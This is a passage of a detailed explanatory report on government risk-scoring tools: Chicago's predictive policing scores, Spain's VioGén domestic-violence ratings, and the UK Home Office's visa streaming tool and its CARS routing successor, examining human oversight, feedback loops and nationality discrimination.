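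The department continued to use the system and expanded it. By July 2018 it held scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone police had arrested at least once in a four-year period received a score, whether or not they had been convicted. The score now estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting as either victim or offender, without distinguishing between the two. Someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour could have a score, but a shooting victim with no arrest record could not, because police did not assign identification numbers to victims.

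Department orders called the score one factor among several for referring people to "custom notifications", which offered them social services. Several officials, including a bureau chief, told the inspectors that this was the scores' only purpose. But other orders linked the scores to a strategy against gangs and to a programme of tougher prosecution for repeat offenders, in which a score was one of ten possible criteria. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read.

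A score could therefore leave a person worse off even if no official relied on it alone. Suppose police arrested a man and released him without charge, but the arrest raised his score, and the higher score contributed to his receiving a custom notification. Under the department's own order, that notification could lead to harsher charges the next time police arrested him, even though the first arrest had led to none. Prosecutors and officers would have made each of those choices, with the score as one consideration among several.

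The inspectors also found that any sworn officer could look up the scores and that nobody monitored how officers used them. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander thought about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while the department's own data identified 16 per cent as confirmed members. An officer who believed this would read far more into a score than the model could support. Department staff said no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office had received the scores under a 2015 agreement, and the state's attorney, who prosecutes cases, sometimes received them too.

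Nobody evaluated the second to fifth versions of the model. When RAND published its study of the first, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. This answer is convenient for any agency that revises its software often, because the agency can always dismiss evidence about a version that no longer exists. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. It had never obtained the algorithm from the institute that built it and had no plan to run the programme without outside money.

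### VioGén: which way an officer may move the score

In Spain, the score determines how much protection a woman receives from a violent partner or former partner, so the main danger for her is a rating that is too low, rather than too high as in Durham and Chicago.

Spain launched VioGén in 2007. When a woman makes an official complaint, police ask her a standard set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, calls it a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the items that research has linked most closely to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the exact formula. Once the level is set, an officer chooses from the measures assigned to it, which range from occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest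 levels to an alarm button at the highest.

VioGén's risk score is officially a recommendation, and officers may raise it if they think the danger is greater, but not lower it. This is a sensible safeguard, since it stops an officer who doubts a woman's account from reducing her protection. However, it requires the officer to notice that the score is too low and act on it, which takes more police time.

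AlgorithmWatch reports that police officers kept VioGén's automatic risk score in 95 per cent of cases, and attributes the figure to a 2014 study. The research organisation Eticas gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which summarises *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas worked from outside the system, by reverse engineering, so it probably took the number from the older study. If so, both reports rely on a single measurement made early in the system's life.

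Gemma Galdon, who founded Eticas, told ABC News that if police were "just pressing enter" on 95 to 98 per cent of results, this was not meaningful human intervention. She may be right, but a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove that officers deferred to the score. Some will have thought about it and agreed. Others may have thought it too high, and if they could only raise it, their disagreement would be counted as acceptance. Officers can also affect the result earlier, by how they ask the questions and record the answers. It is hard for a woman to correct any of this. Only 35 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed knew their risk score, and 80 per cent reported problems with the system.

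Some women have died after VioGén rated their risk as low. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, has an entry titled *Fatalities Reportedly Occur Despite VioGén Algorithm's Low or Negligible Risk Scores* that includes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her after she received a low rating. Such cases show how serious the consequences of a low rating can be, but not whether VioGén performs worse than officers would without it. Even a good system would give low ratings to some women whose partners later attacked them, because it rates so many women as low risk.

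A fair test would compare how often violence recurred at each risk level and account for the protection police gave. Otherwise, a high rating could look wrong when police protection was the reason nothing happened to the woman. Galdon told ABC News that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after they were scored. If that is correct, nobody could have done this test, and VioGén's builders had less to learn from than Durham's, who could check their forecasts against two years of arrests.

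Starting in 2018, Eticas offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit. Eticas says officials welcomed the idea but took no action, while ABC News says the government refused.

### Two ways out of the rule in UK policing

After Durham abandoned HART, other British forces went on predicting crime. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* that almost three-quarters of forces, at least 33, had used such systems, including the Metropolitan Police, West Midlands and Essex. In their 2017 evidence, Oswald and Urwin had cited a figure of 14 per cent from a study based on freedom of information requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study asked about algorithms for analysing intelligence and Amnesty counted any predictive system a force had used, but the different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

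Amnesty wants the systems banned. It argues that they breach the UK's human rights obligations because they learn from records of policing that already fell more heavily on poor and Black communities. Durham's own researchers had warned in a 2017 paper that extra arrests in postcodes with many high ratings could feed back into the next version of the model. WIRED UK reported that the force planned to drop one of its two postcode predictors.

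Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* reports that 32 of the 33 forces had used predictions about places. The restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't cover these tools, even without a "decision support" label, because a forecast about a street is not a decision about a person. The EU's later ban on some crime prediction also covers only predictions about individuals. Kate Bowers, a crime scientist at University College London who has helped to develop such tools, told MPs at the same hearing as Urwin that police had perhaps adopted them more freely because they seemed a small step from the crime maps that managers already used. She also thought the tools were less prone to feedback when they used crimes reported by the public instead of arrests.

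Even so, a map can determine whom the police meet. An officer who stops a man on a street that the software has flagged makes that decision personally and can give reasons for it. But the officer would not have met the man if the software had flagged a street across town instead.

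## 2015 to 2020: the UK visa streaming tool

In 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began using a "streaming tool" to decide how closely to examine each visa application. The software rated applications Green, Amber or Red before an official decided them, and nationality was one of the factors it used. The Home Office said it used the ratings only to allocate work. Two campaign groups argued that the ratings influenced who got a visa, and took the department to court. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge had heard the case.

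### A tree of yes/no questions

UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that handles visa applications, processed about 2.9 million applications in 2015–16, more than three-quarters of them for short visits. Between 2006 and early 2017 it moved decisions from local visa sections to large centres, cutting the number of places that decided applications from 110 to 16. Officers in Croydon, in south London, now decided visit applications from Algiers, Tunis and St Petersburg, and fewer of them had worked in the countries the applications came from.

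*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) is the fullest public account of the tool. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose reports go to Parliament, and his team examined the two centres between November 2016 and March 2017. The report describes a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a rating. The Home Office did not publish the questions. In a tree of this type, the first question might be whether the applicant had visited the UK before. If so, the next might be whether they had left on time, and a second yes might lead to a Green rating.

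Green meant low risk, usually with some evidence that the person had kept to the rules before. Amber meant that the evidence was thin or evenly balanced. Red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal appear more likely. This is a strange way to define risk, because it partly predicts the officer's decision rather than the applicant's behaviour. An officer who opened a Red file learned from the colour that colleagues often refused similar applications.

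UKVI staff fed the tool data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of their visas, and updated it with intelligence and feedback from officers. Centres abroad could adapt it to local conditions. Istanbul changed its version more often than Croydon, and its staff seemed to trust the ratings less as a result. In Croydon, temporarily removing a single question turned some Green cases Amber. This made more work for officers, because Amber and Red applications required more scrutiny, which could mean verifying documents, telephoning an employer or interviewing the applicant's sponsor in the UK.

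Istanbul also had a fourth rating, Super Green, for people who had travelled to the UK before and were applying in similar circumstances. UKVI told the inspectors that these cases needed "limited or no judgement", so clerks one grade below the usual officers could decide them. The arrangement came close to letting software issue visas, though the applicants it favoured had no reason to object.

### Six minutes for Green, eighteen for Red

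The inspectors obtained Croydon's results for visit visas in January and February 2017. The table shows them beside the centre's daily targets, which managers called benchmarks. The numbers of refusals are calculated from Bolt's percentages, and the minutes are based on an officer working for 7.5 hours without a break.

| Rating | Applications | Issued | Refused | Decisions per officer per day | Minutes per case |
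|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 3.64% (about 494) | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 18.92% (about 693) | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 51.41% (about 3,301) | 25 | 18 |

Red applications made up 27 per cent of the total and almost three-quarters of the refusals. The pace of work varied a lot around the targets. Croydon officers averaged 76 visit decisions a day in June 2016 and 34 in September. Istanbul reported an average of 137 at its autumn peak, which leaves an average of just over three minutes per application across all colours.

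A Red applicant was 14 times as likely as a Green one to be refused, but the extra scrutiny can't explain all of that. If Green applications had deserved refusal as often as officers refused Red ones, officers would have missed 13 of every 14 bad Green applications, which is hard to believe even at six minutes each. The tool took account of whether people had complied with the rules before, so Croydon's Red applicants very probably had weaker cases on average. Some of the gap may still have arisen because officers had more time to find faults in Red applications, or because they expected a refusal and talked themselves into one. The figures do not separate these causes.

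Croydon's results for settlement, meaning applications to live in the UK, look quite different. Over the same two months, the centre issued visas for 72.22 per cent of settlement applications rated Red but only 62.5 per cent of those rated Amber. If officers had simply followed the colours, Amber applications would have had the higher rate. But Bolt gives no totals, and the groups could have been as small as 18 Red and 8 Amber applications.

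In the visit figures, officers issued visas to 3,120 applicants rated Red, nearly half of that group, so they did not simply approve what the software suggested. The New York immigration office, by contrast, departed from fewer than 2 per cent of its software's detention recommendations in 2018. Anyone arguing that Croydon's refusals were solely automated decisions would have had to explain why officers issued those visas.

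### The decisions that managers checked

An officer needed a manager's approval to issue a visa to a Red applicant. Managers also treated the refusal of a Green application as a deviation to check. They did not have to review decisions that matched the rating, except in general quality checks. Croydon's managers told the inspectors that they had been unable to do any random sampling.

The centre had five managers in post, out of an agreed eight. Refusals of Green applicants and visas issued to Red applicants together came to more than 3,600 in the two months, or about 18 per manager every working day. An officer who thought a Red applicant deserved a visa had to add to that queue, but could refuse the same applicant by writing a refusal notice, without involving a manager.

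Green files had the opposite bias, towards approval. Guidance told officers to keep no copies of documents when they issued a visa to a Green applicant. To refuse one, they had to copy the relevant papers, write a notice and go through a manager's check. In Croydon officers did their own photocopying, and their targets made no allowance for it. With 75 files to finish in a day, the easiest way to deal with a Green one was to issue the visa.

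The Home Office's defence of the tool depended on officers assessing each application for themselves, but the records were poor evidence of whether they had. Of 40 notes explaining why Croydon had issued a visit visa, 25 were incomplete or generic. Thirteen Croydon notes used almost the same paragraph, which recorded that the tool had rated the application Green and that the officer was satisfied with the evidence. In one Amber case, the note recorded that an officer had completed a second level of extra checks, but UKVI admitted that nobody had done any. In 81 of 409 cases across both centres, the inspectors could not confirm from the papers on file that the decision was reasonable. An officer who pasted in a standard paragraph may still have read the file carefully, but the note could not show this.

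Managers in both centres stressed that the rating was only an indicator of risk. But when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the ratings to justify them. In one case, an officer's recorded reason for issuing a visa wrongly described the sponsor as a British citizen. The Home Office replied that the decision was right and that the tool had rated the application low risk. If the rating only determined how much attention an application should get, it was not evidence that the decision was right.

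### "A de facto decision-making tool"

People often quote the best-known phrase about the streaming tool, from Bolt's report, as a stronger finding than he made. Foxglove, one of the two campaign groups, cited the inspection for the claim that the tool "had become" a de facto decision-making tool, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Bolt wrote only that there was "a risk" of this. He thought sorting applications was sensible, given how many there were.

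Unlike the campaigners, he was mainly concerned about Green applications, because officers had so little time for them and managers checked only the refusals. He feared confirmation bias, an unconscious tendency to look for evidence that fits the rating and neglect evidence that contradicts it. In a Green file, this would lead an officer to issue a visa that the rules did not allow. The campaigners applied his phrase to Red files, where the same bias would lead to wrongful refusals. His reasoning supports this use, but he did not investigate how often either mistake happened.

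The blog also gives success rates of about 99.5 per cent for Green and 48.59 per cent for Red. Bolt reported the same Red rate, and a rate of 96.36 per cent for Green visit visas in Croydon.

Bolt recommended that the Home Office address the risk of confirmation bias in Green cases that ended in a visa. The Home Office rejected this in its formal reply of July 2017, saying that streaming did not determine how an officer made the final decision and that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour. It also described checks introduced in April 2017, after the inspectors' visits, which sampled decisions from every stream and included a daily random check.

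The new checks answered part of the criticism, since a manager could now catch a Green-rated application that an officer had wrongly approved. The Home Office's main argument, that officers had to assess each case, was weaker. Bolt had argued that an officer who carries out every required step may still weigh the evidence differently after seeing a colour, and a rule requiring an assessment does not prevent that. The Home Office could have tested for this effect by hiding the ratings from some officers and comparing their decisions with those of the rest.

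### Permission to look harder at some nationalities

The Equality Act 2010 bars public bodies from discriminating by race when they provide a service. The Act defines race to include nationality, but it makes exceptions for immigration. Neal (2023) explains in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that a minister can authorise officials to discriminate directly by nationality. David Neal succeeded Bolt, and his inspectors looked back at the streaming tool while examining its replacement.

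One such authorisation took effect on 26 February 2015. It let officials give greater scrutiny or priority to particular nationalities, which the Home Office would identify from statistics and intelligence, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015). Croydon adopted the streaming tool in the same quarter. But the authorisation replaced one from 2011, so the Home Office had legal authority to treat nationalities differently before it had the software.

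The Home Office also cited the 2015 authorisation in its defence in at least one dispute about individual refusals. Landmark Chambers' *Permission to apply for judicial review granted in an entry clearance case* describes the challenge, brought by people whom an officer had refused permission to visit family. They argued that the officer's reasons discriminated by national origin.

The authorisation permitted closer scrutiny but did not permit officials to count nationality against an applicant in the final decision. The Home Office's description of the tool was therefore legally useful beyond data protection law. The authorisation probably covered the colours if they only guided how closely officers examined an application, but if they also made officers more willing to refuse, the Home Office was discriminating without permission.

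The cause of the refusal gap is therefore legally important. If an officer used the extra twelve minutes to discover a forged bank statement and refused a Red applicant because of it, the refusal was the kind of result the authorisation was for. If the officer instead read an ordinary bank statement as suspicious because the file was Red, the colour had affected the decision itself.

### The challenge by JCWI and Foxglove

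The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on the use of technology, announced their legal challenge to the tool in October 2019. According to Computer Weekly, the tool had attracted attention when a group of lawyers saw it on a visit to the visa centre in Sheffield. The government would not explain how it worked, citing an immigration exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, according to *JCWI and technology campaign group Foxglove launch legal challenge*, published by the immigration law news service EIN.

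Over months of letters, the Home Office confirmed to Foxglove that nationality was one of the relevant factors. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, people whose nationality was on a list of "suspect" ones automatically got a Red rating, while other nationalities could contribute to an Amber or Red rating in combination with other facts. The Home Office acknowledged that it had a list of higher-risk countries but did not name them.

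JCWI filed its claim in June 2020, with Foxglove's support. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of two of JCWI's barristers, sets out the main grounds. The first was that the tool directly discriminated on race because it took account of nationality. The second was that it was irrational, since refusals of "suspect" nationalities helped to keep them on the list. JCWI also argued that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias in officers, who used them as an aid to their decisions. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, another complaint was that the Home Office had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment.

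Neither account mentions the ban on solely automated decisions. A challenge based on it would have been hard to win, because officers were issuing visas to almost half of Red applicants. Under the Equality Act, a claimant can succeed if nationality led to worse treatment, even if a person made the final decision.

Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the group's own account of the case, mentions another harm, which refusal rates don't measure. Universities and charities told the group that they had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to the UK. People who don't apply because they expect a refusal don't appear in the figures, so a list of suspect nationalities could do considerable damage even if the tool rated no application Red. The account gives no numbers, and it is hard to know how common this was.

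### How a nationality could stay on the list

The feedback loop depended on what the Home Office counted as "adverse events". According to the UK Human Rights Blog, a nationality could go on the list if officials associated it with many of these events, which included overstaying and unauthorised work by visitors as well as officers' own decisions to refuse visas.

The numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B each have 1,000 applicants a year, and in each country 100 of the applications contain a fault that justifies refusal. Officers find the fault in half of the faulty applications rated Green and in all of those rated Red. If a country had more than 80 adverse events in the previous year, it goes on the list and all its applicants are rated Red. Neither country is on the list at first. Each normally has 10 overstayers a year, but in the first year a dishonest travel agent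 in Country A raises its number to 40.

| Year | Country | Rating | Refusals | Overstayers | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Green | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 1 | B | Green | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | A | Red | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | B | Green | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | A | Red | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | B | Green | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Country A had a real problem in the first year, so putting it on the list was reasonable. By the second year the travel agent is gone and the two countries are identical, but A has almost twice as many adverse events as B. A will stay on the list in every later year, because the 100 refusals alone would keep it there even if nobody from A overstayed again.

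Country A would come off the list only if its applicants submitted 70 or fewer faulty applications. Country B, which gets the lighter check, could have up to 140 without being added. Any country with 71 to 140 faulty applications keeps the status it started with.

In this example officers make no unfair decisions. If confirmation bias also led them to refuse 20 sound applications from A each year because the files are Red, A's total would rise to 130, and it would have to cut its faulty applications to 50 to escape the Red rating.

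The blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, a technique in which software adjusts itself according to the results of its own actions. Nothing in Bolt's description suggests the streaming tool did this. It followed a tree of questions, and UKVI staff updated the data. The loop was part of an office procedure, and the Home Office could have broken it by leaving refusals out of the count. In the example, a rule that ignored refusals and listed any country with more than 20 overstayers would have put Country A on the list after its bad year and taken it off a year later.

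It is uncertain how strong the loop was in practice. The loop requires refusals to make up a large part of the count, and closer scrutiny to produce more refusals than lighter scrutiny would have for the same people. The Home Office did not disclose its list or the weight it gave each factor, so outsiders could show that the design allowed a loop but could not measure one.

### The letter of 3 August 2020

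The Home Office's public defence had hardly changed since 2017. When JCWI and Foxglove announced their challenge, a spokesperson told the Guardian that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", and that it complied with the Equality Act.

On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote to the claimants on behalf of Priti Patel, the home secretary, to say that she would suspend the tool from 7 August while the Home Office redesigned how it allocated applications. The Home Office would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign, but the lawyers added that this did not mean she accepted the allegations. They invited the claimants to withdraw the case. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes the letter at length.

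In the letter, the lawyers attributed the timing to the pandemic, because few people were applying for visas. They also wrote that the Home Office had already stopped using the tool for many types of application. By then it covered visit visas and a few smaller categories, including short-term study and overseas domestic workers. Foxglove had described the tool as processing every visa application to the UK. That had been UKVI's aim in its business plan for 2016 to 2020, but the description was no longer accurate by the summer of 2020.

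Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy director, said that the decision "effectively concedes the claim", according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. The Home Office told the Guardian that it did not accept the allegations. The letter is consistent with the Home Office giving up the tool because its lawyers expected to lose. It is also consistent with the department believing the tool was lawful but wanting to avoid an expensive court case or the disclosure of documents it wanted to keep secret.

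Senior Home Office managers later acknowledged to Neal's inspectors that the legal challenge had made them reconsider their approach. They also described the drop in applications as a good opportunity to replace the tool with one they were confident complied with the Equality Act. The pandemic therefore seems to have been a real reason for acting that summer, but probably not the only one.

Foxglove called the outcome the first successful judicial review of a government algorithm in the UK. The claimants got the suspension they had asked for. They had also asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful, but no hearing took place, so the Home Office did not have to defend its list of nationalities in court. No judge ruled on the discrimination claim, or on whether a colour that changes how an officer reads a file is part of the decision. The Home Office replaced the tool with an interim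 system for sorting applications, which its lawyers promised would not take nationality into account.

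## 2020 to 2026: the routing system that replaced the streaming tool

The Home Office suspended the streaming tool in August 2020 but kept sorting visa applications. The replacement labels each one "complex" or "non-complex" instead of Red, Amber or Green, and by 2025 it was sorting almost three million visit applications a year. The Home Office says the new system only directs work to the right staff, and it used to say the same about the colour ratings.

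### Four questions and no nationality

From 6 August 2020, the staff who uploaded visit applications checked each form by hand against four conditions, which Neal lists in the 2023 inspection report:

- The applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of the countries of Europe's Schengen or economic areas, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's stated annual income.
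- The applicant, or whoever was paying, had been in work for the past two years.
- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

An application that met at least three of the four conditions counted as non-complex and went to an administrative officer, the junior grade. The rest counted as complex and went to executive officers, one grade higher. Nationality did not directly affect the routing. The travel condition favoured people from countries whose citizens travel easily, but anyone with a steady job who planned a short, affordable trip could meet the other three.

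This lasted almost fifteen months. On 30 October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications could get closer examination. It also added tables of telephone numbers and email addresses that had appeared in fraudulent applications. In November it moved the sorting to a partly automated database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

### How nationality came back

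The legal basis was a new ministerial authorisation. Like the one from 2015, it let officials examine some nationalities more rigorously, which the Equality Act would otherwise forbid. A nationality can go on the list because many of its nationals have claimed asylum in the UK, or because officers often refuse its applicants for deception, such as using forged documents. Officials told Neal's inspectors that they updated the list twice a year.

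CARS applies the list through risk profiles, which are combinations of facts that the Home Office has linked to abuse. In the department's example, a profile covers first-time travellers of a listed nationality who live in their own country and work for a particular employer, because such applicants had submitted forged bank statements. Officials must support each profile with data and an equality impact assessment, a written study of how the profile affects groups that the Equality Act protects.

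At the end of 2022, CARS had 41 profiles that classified applications as complex. They covered 21 nationalities, and none relied on nationality alone. A separate rule sent applicants of four low-risk nationalities straight to the non-complex group, so nationality alone could help an applicant but not count against one.

Some profiles were still very broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain visa centre. The Home Office justified it on the grounds that about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not recommend any particular check, and the inspectors struggled to see how it would deal with the risk. The Home Office replied that sending an application to an executive officer "is additional scrutiny". This is awkward because the department also presents routing as a way of allocating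 work, but it had to call routing scrutiny to rely on the authorisation.

### What the inspectors found in 2023

Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law, as long as the Home Office kept its reviews up to date. One senior manager called it "legally bulletproof". But the inspectors looked at 45 profiles, counting the four low-risk nationalities separately, and found that 13 were overdue for review and another 13 had no review date. Five of the ten equality assessments they read closely cited Wikipedia for statistics.

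The published guidance was also out of date. It did not mention that CARS was sending everyone in a certain age group, worldwide, to the non-complex queue. The only assessment of this rule covered a single visa centre.

According to the equality assessments, routing would make little difference to the service applicants received. The inspectors tested this on 6,280 applications that arrived on 1 November 2022. Officers decided 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50 per cent of the complex ones, although both groups had paid the same fee.

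The inspectors read 100 files to see whether the label influenced decisions. In 81 they found no evidence that it had. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the routing into account. Staff said this was a standard sentence, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an officer of the right grade had decided the case. The result is mildly reassuring, but an officer who reads a file more suspiciously because of its label may not notice this, and so would not record it.

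The November figures are better evidence that officers used their own judgement. CARS had labelled 3,620 of those applications non-complex, and junior officers passed 529 of them, about one in seven, up to the higher grade, even though files they passed on did not count towards their daily target. But junior officers can override the label only to give an application more scrutiny.

One manager told the inspectors that CARS influenced decisions less than its predecessor had: "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." The remark is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's earlier defence of the streaming tool, though it was one person's view, and Croydon's officers had not followed the colours that closely.

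### The offices' own lists

Some staff sorted applications in ways that CARS did not authorise. One office ignored the non-complex label on applications from certain visa centres and gave them to executive officers. In one office, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. Another office kept a shared digital notebook of warning signs, which the inspectors considered effectively risk profiles. Some entries involved characteristics protected by the Equality Act, and nobody had assessed their effect.

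These arrangements could affect an applicant in the same way as an official profile, without the controls on official profiles. That makes them workarounds, but nothing in the report suggests that staff wanted to evade equality law. They may have found the official route too slow or too strict. Intelligence staff said that managers had rejected a profile they proposed as too narrow, despite strong evidence for it.

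A different shortcut affected people who did match an official profile. The published policy was to send them to a specialist team, which would decide whether to carry out the check that the profile recommended, such as asking a bank to verify a statement. For one nationality, officers sent the file to the specialists only if they meant to grant the visa, and otherwise refused it without the check. The check could therefore lead to a refusal but could not prevent one, so it could not help applicants whose genuine bank statements looked suspicious, who would have benefited from it most. A manager said that the original procedure had created too much work and that a senior manager had approved the change.

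Neal recommended ending practices that broke policy. The Home Office accepted this and the report's four other recommendations, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas, Status*.

### How CARS sorts an application

The current procedure for visit visas dates from April 2023. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) describes three steps:

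1. CARS compares the application with the risk profiles and with the tables of data from past frauds. A match makes the application complex and ends the process.
2. If there is no match, CARS looks for a single strong indicator. A record of obeying immigration rules on earlier trips can make the application non-complex, while declaring a criminal record makes it complex.
3. If step 2 settles nothing, CARS checks nine weaker points in the applicant's favour. The application is non-complex if it has at least three, including one that officials can verify from objective evidence or their own records. Otherwise it is complex.

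The complex group therefore contains both people the Home Office has some reason to doubt and people it simply knows too little about. Student visa applications, by contrast, are non-complex unless something counts against them, because a university or college sponsors each student.

Suppose two colleagues work for the employer whose staff had submitted forged bank statements. They earn the same salary and are planning their first trip to the UK. One is a citizen of the country where they live, which is on the minister's list, and the other is a foreign resident whose own country is not. The first matches the profile at step 1, so CARS never considers the points in her favour. The second goes through to step 3 and may well be classed as non-complex.

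A false match can also keep an applicant out of the quicker queue. CARS compares only the last nine digits of telephone numbers, so staff have to confirm that the whole number is the same. If it is not, they cancel the extra checks but still send the application to an executive officer.

Junior officers may grant visit visas but not refuse them, and must pass on any application that raises doubts. Executive officers can grant or refuse, and can see the profiles so that they understand why CARS labelled an application complex, but the Home Office tells them not to base their assessment on the label. An officer who reads that an applicant's employer is associated with forged bank statements will examine the applicant's own statements carefully, as intended, but may find it hard to ignore the warning if the evidence is finely balanced. Managers told Neal's inspectors that they wanted officers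 to know about such risks because someone unaware of them might make the wrong decision. This is reasonable, but it means a profile can affect how an officer weighs evidence as well as who gets the file.

### "Not a decision-making tool"

The latest evidence comes from *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026), which the chief inspector, John Tuckett, published in June 2026. His predecessor, David Bolt, whose 2017 report had warned about the streaming tool, led the inspection in 2025.

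By then the Home Office had more than 200 risk profiles for visit visas and between 50 and 70 for students. It had also extended CARS to other routes, and its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) has separate versions for students, marriage and family visas, and refugee family reunion. In July 2025 a minister signed an authorisation covering skilled workers, and officials were considering whether to use CARS for them too.

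Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Home Office received 4,229,875 visit applications, and CARS routed 896,185 (21.2 per cent) of them as complex. On the day that Neal's inspectors examined in 2022, the share was 42 per cent. One day is a small sample, but managers said at the time that they wanted to route more applications as non-complex.

Visit officers rotated among three groups of countries, each with its own daily targets. These ranged from 22 to 35 decisions for complex applications and from 35 to 80 for non-complex ones. In a 7.5-hour day, that allows 13 to 20 minutes for a complex application and 6 to 13 minutes for a non-complex one. In 2017, Croydon's targets had allowed 18 minutes for Red applications and 6 for Green, so a difference in time remained after the system changed.

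The Home Office maintains that CARS is "not a decision-making tool". The inspection report says that CARS makes the work more efficient but that "the routing does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives". Both statements can be true, because the routing happens before a person makes the final decision on the visa. The Home Office's guidance for students calls CARS "a fully automated routing solution" but denies that it is automated decision-making. Since the software chooses the label without human judgement, the Home Office's position depends on the label not counting as a decision in its own right.

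Students are the only group for whom the inspectors published what happened after a complex label. There were 29,402 such cases between 1 March 2024 and 10 April 2025.

| What officers did | Share of cases | Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra checks or interview | 42.9% | Visa issued | 68.8% |
| Interview only | 18.7% | Refused | 23.0% |
| Document checks only | 9.1% | Withdrawn | 7.2% |
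| Interview and document checks | 27.7% | | |

Executive officers clearly did not treat "complex" as an instruction to refuse. The 42.9 per cent is harder to interpret. Officers may have read those applications and judged for themselves that no more checks were needed, as they should. They may also have been short of time, since their target was 25 decisions a day and some student applications took up to 90 minutes. The report does not give a refusal rate for non-complex students, so we cannot tell how much the label mattered.

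Neither inspection published refusal rates by label for visit visas, but the totals allow a rough estimate. In the year to June 2025 the Home Office refused 19.9 per cent of visit applications. If it refused half of the complex ones, as Croydon had done with Red, it must have refused about 12 per cent of the non-complex ones, three times Croydon's rate for Green. If it refused non-complex applications at Croydon's rate for Green, it must have refused about 80 per cent of the complex ones. In the first case officers would be departing from the label more often than they did from the colours, and in the second the label would predict refusal more strongly than Red did.

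### What improved

| | Streaming tool | CARS |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | "Suspect" nationalities automatically rated Red | Listed nationalities count against applicants in combination with other facts |
| Data behind the list or profiles | Overstaying, unauthorised work, visa refusals | Asylum claims by visa holders, refusals for deception |
| Published | Almost nothing | The steps, but not the profiles or most of the attributes |
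| Review | Staff updated it, some centres more often than others | New profiles within six months, then yearly |

The clearest improvement is in the equality assessments. Officials must now justify each profile separately and get a senior manager's approval. In 2025 the inspectors saw a clear rationale and a detailed assessment for each profile they received. Keeping more than 200 assessments up to date is a much bigger task than the one the Home Office was falling behind on in 2022, and Tuckett does not report how many reviews were late.

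The Home Office has also weakened the feedback loop that kept nationalities on the old list. Refusals based on an officer's doubt that the applicant will go home no longer add to the data behind the profiles, but refusals for deception still do. In one week in Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, far more than before CARS was introduced. Staff presumably identified these forgeries correctly, but the number found for each nationality also depends on how often they check its applicants' documents.

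Data on asylum claims have the opposite effect. They cover only people who received visas, so if officers refuse the applicants most likely to claim asylum, the profile will begin to look unnecessary. Overstaying would be a useful third measure, but the Home Office considers its departure records too unreliable to use in profiles.

In his foreword, Bolt called for "some greater transparency", while accepting that the Home Office must not help people to get round legitimate controls. The inspectors did not include this in their five formal recommendations. The Home Office could publish the refusal rates for complex and non-complex visit applications without helping forgers. There is a good case for keeping the profiles themselves secret, since a forger who knew that a profile covered one visa centre could apply at another.

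## 2019 to 2026: UK tools that recommend enforcement, tagging and marriage investigations

The Home Office also uses software on people already in the UK. Unlike CARS, the visa-routing system, some of it proposes a specific step against a named person. One tool recommends enforcement action, and another recommends who should stay on an ankle tag. A third flags couples whose planned marriage may be a sham. The department also uses AI in asylum casework and plans to use it to estimate ages.

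Most of what outsiders know about the first two tools comes from training manuals and impact assessments that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. These documents show what the department told its staff to do. They cannot prove that officials approve recommendations with little thought, which campaigners have inferred from them.

### Choosing an action, then finding people for it

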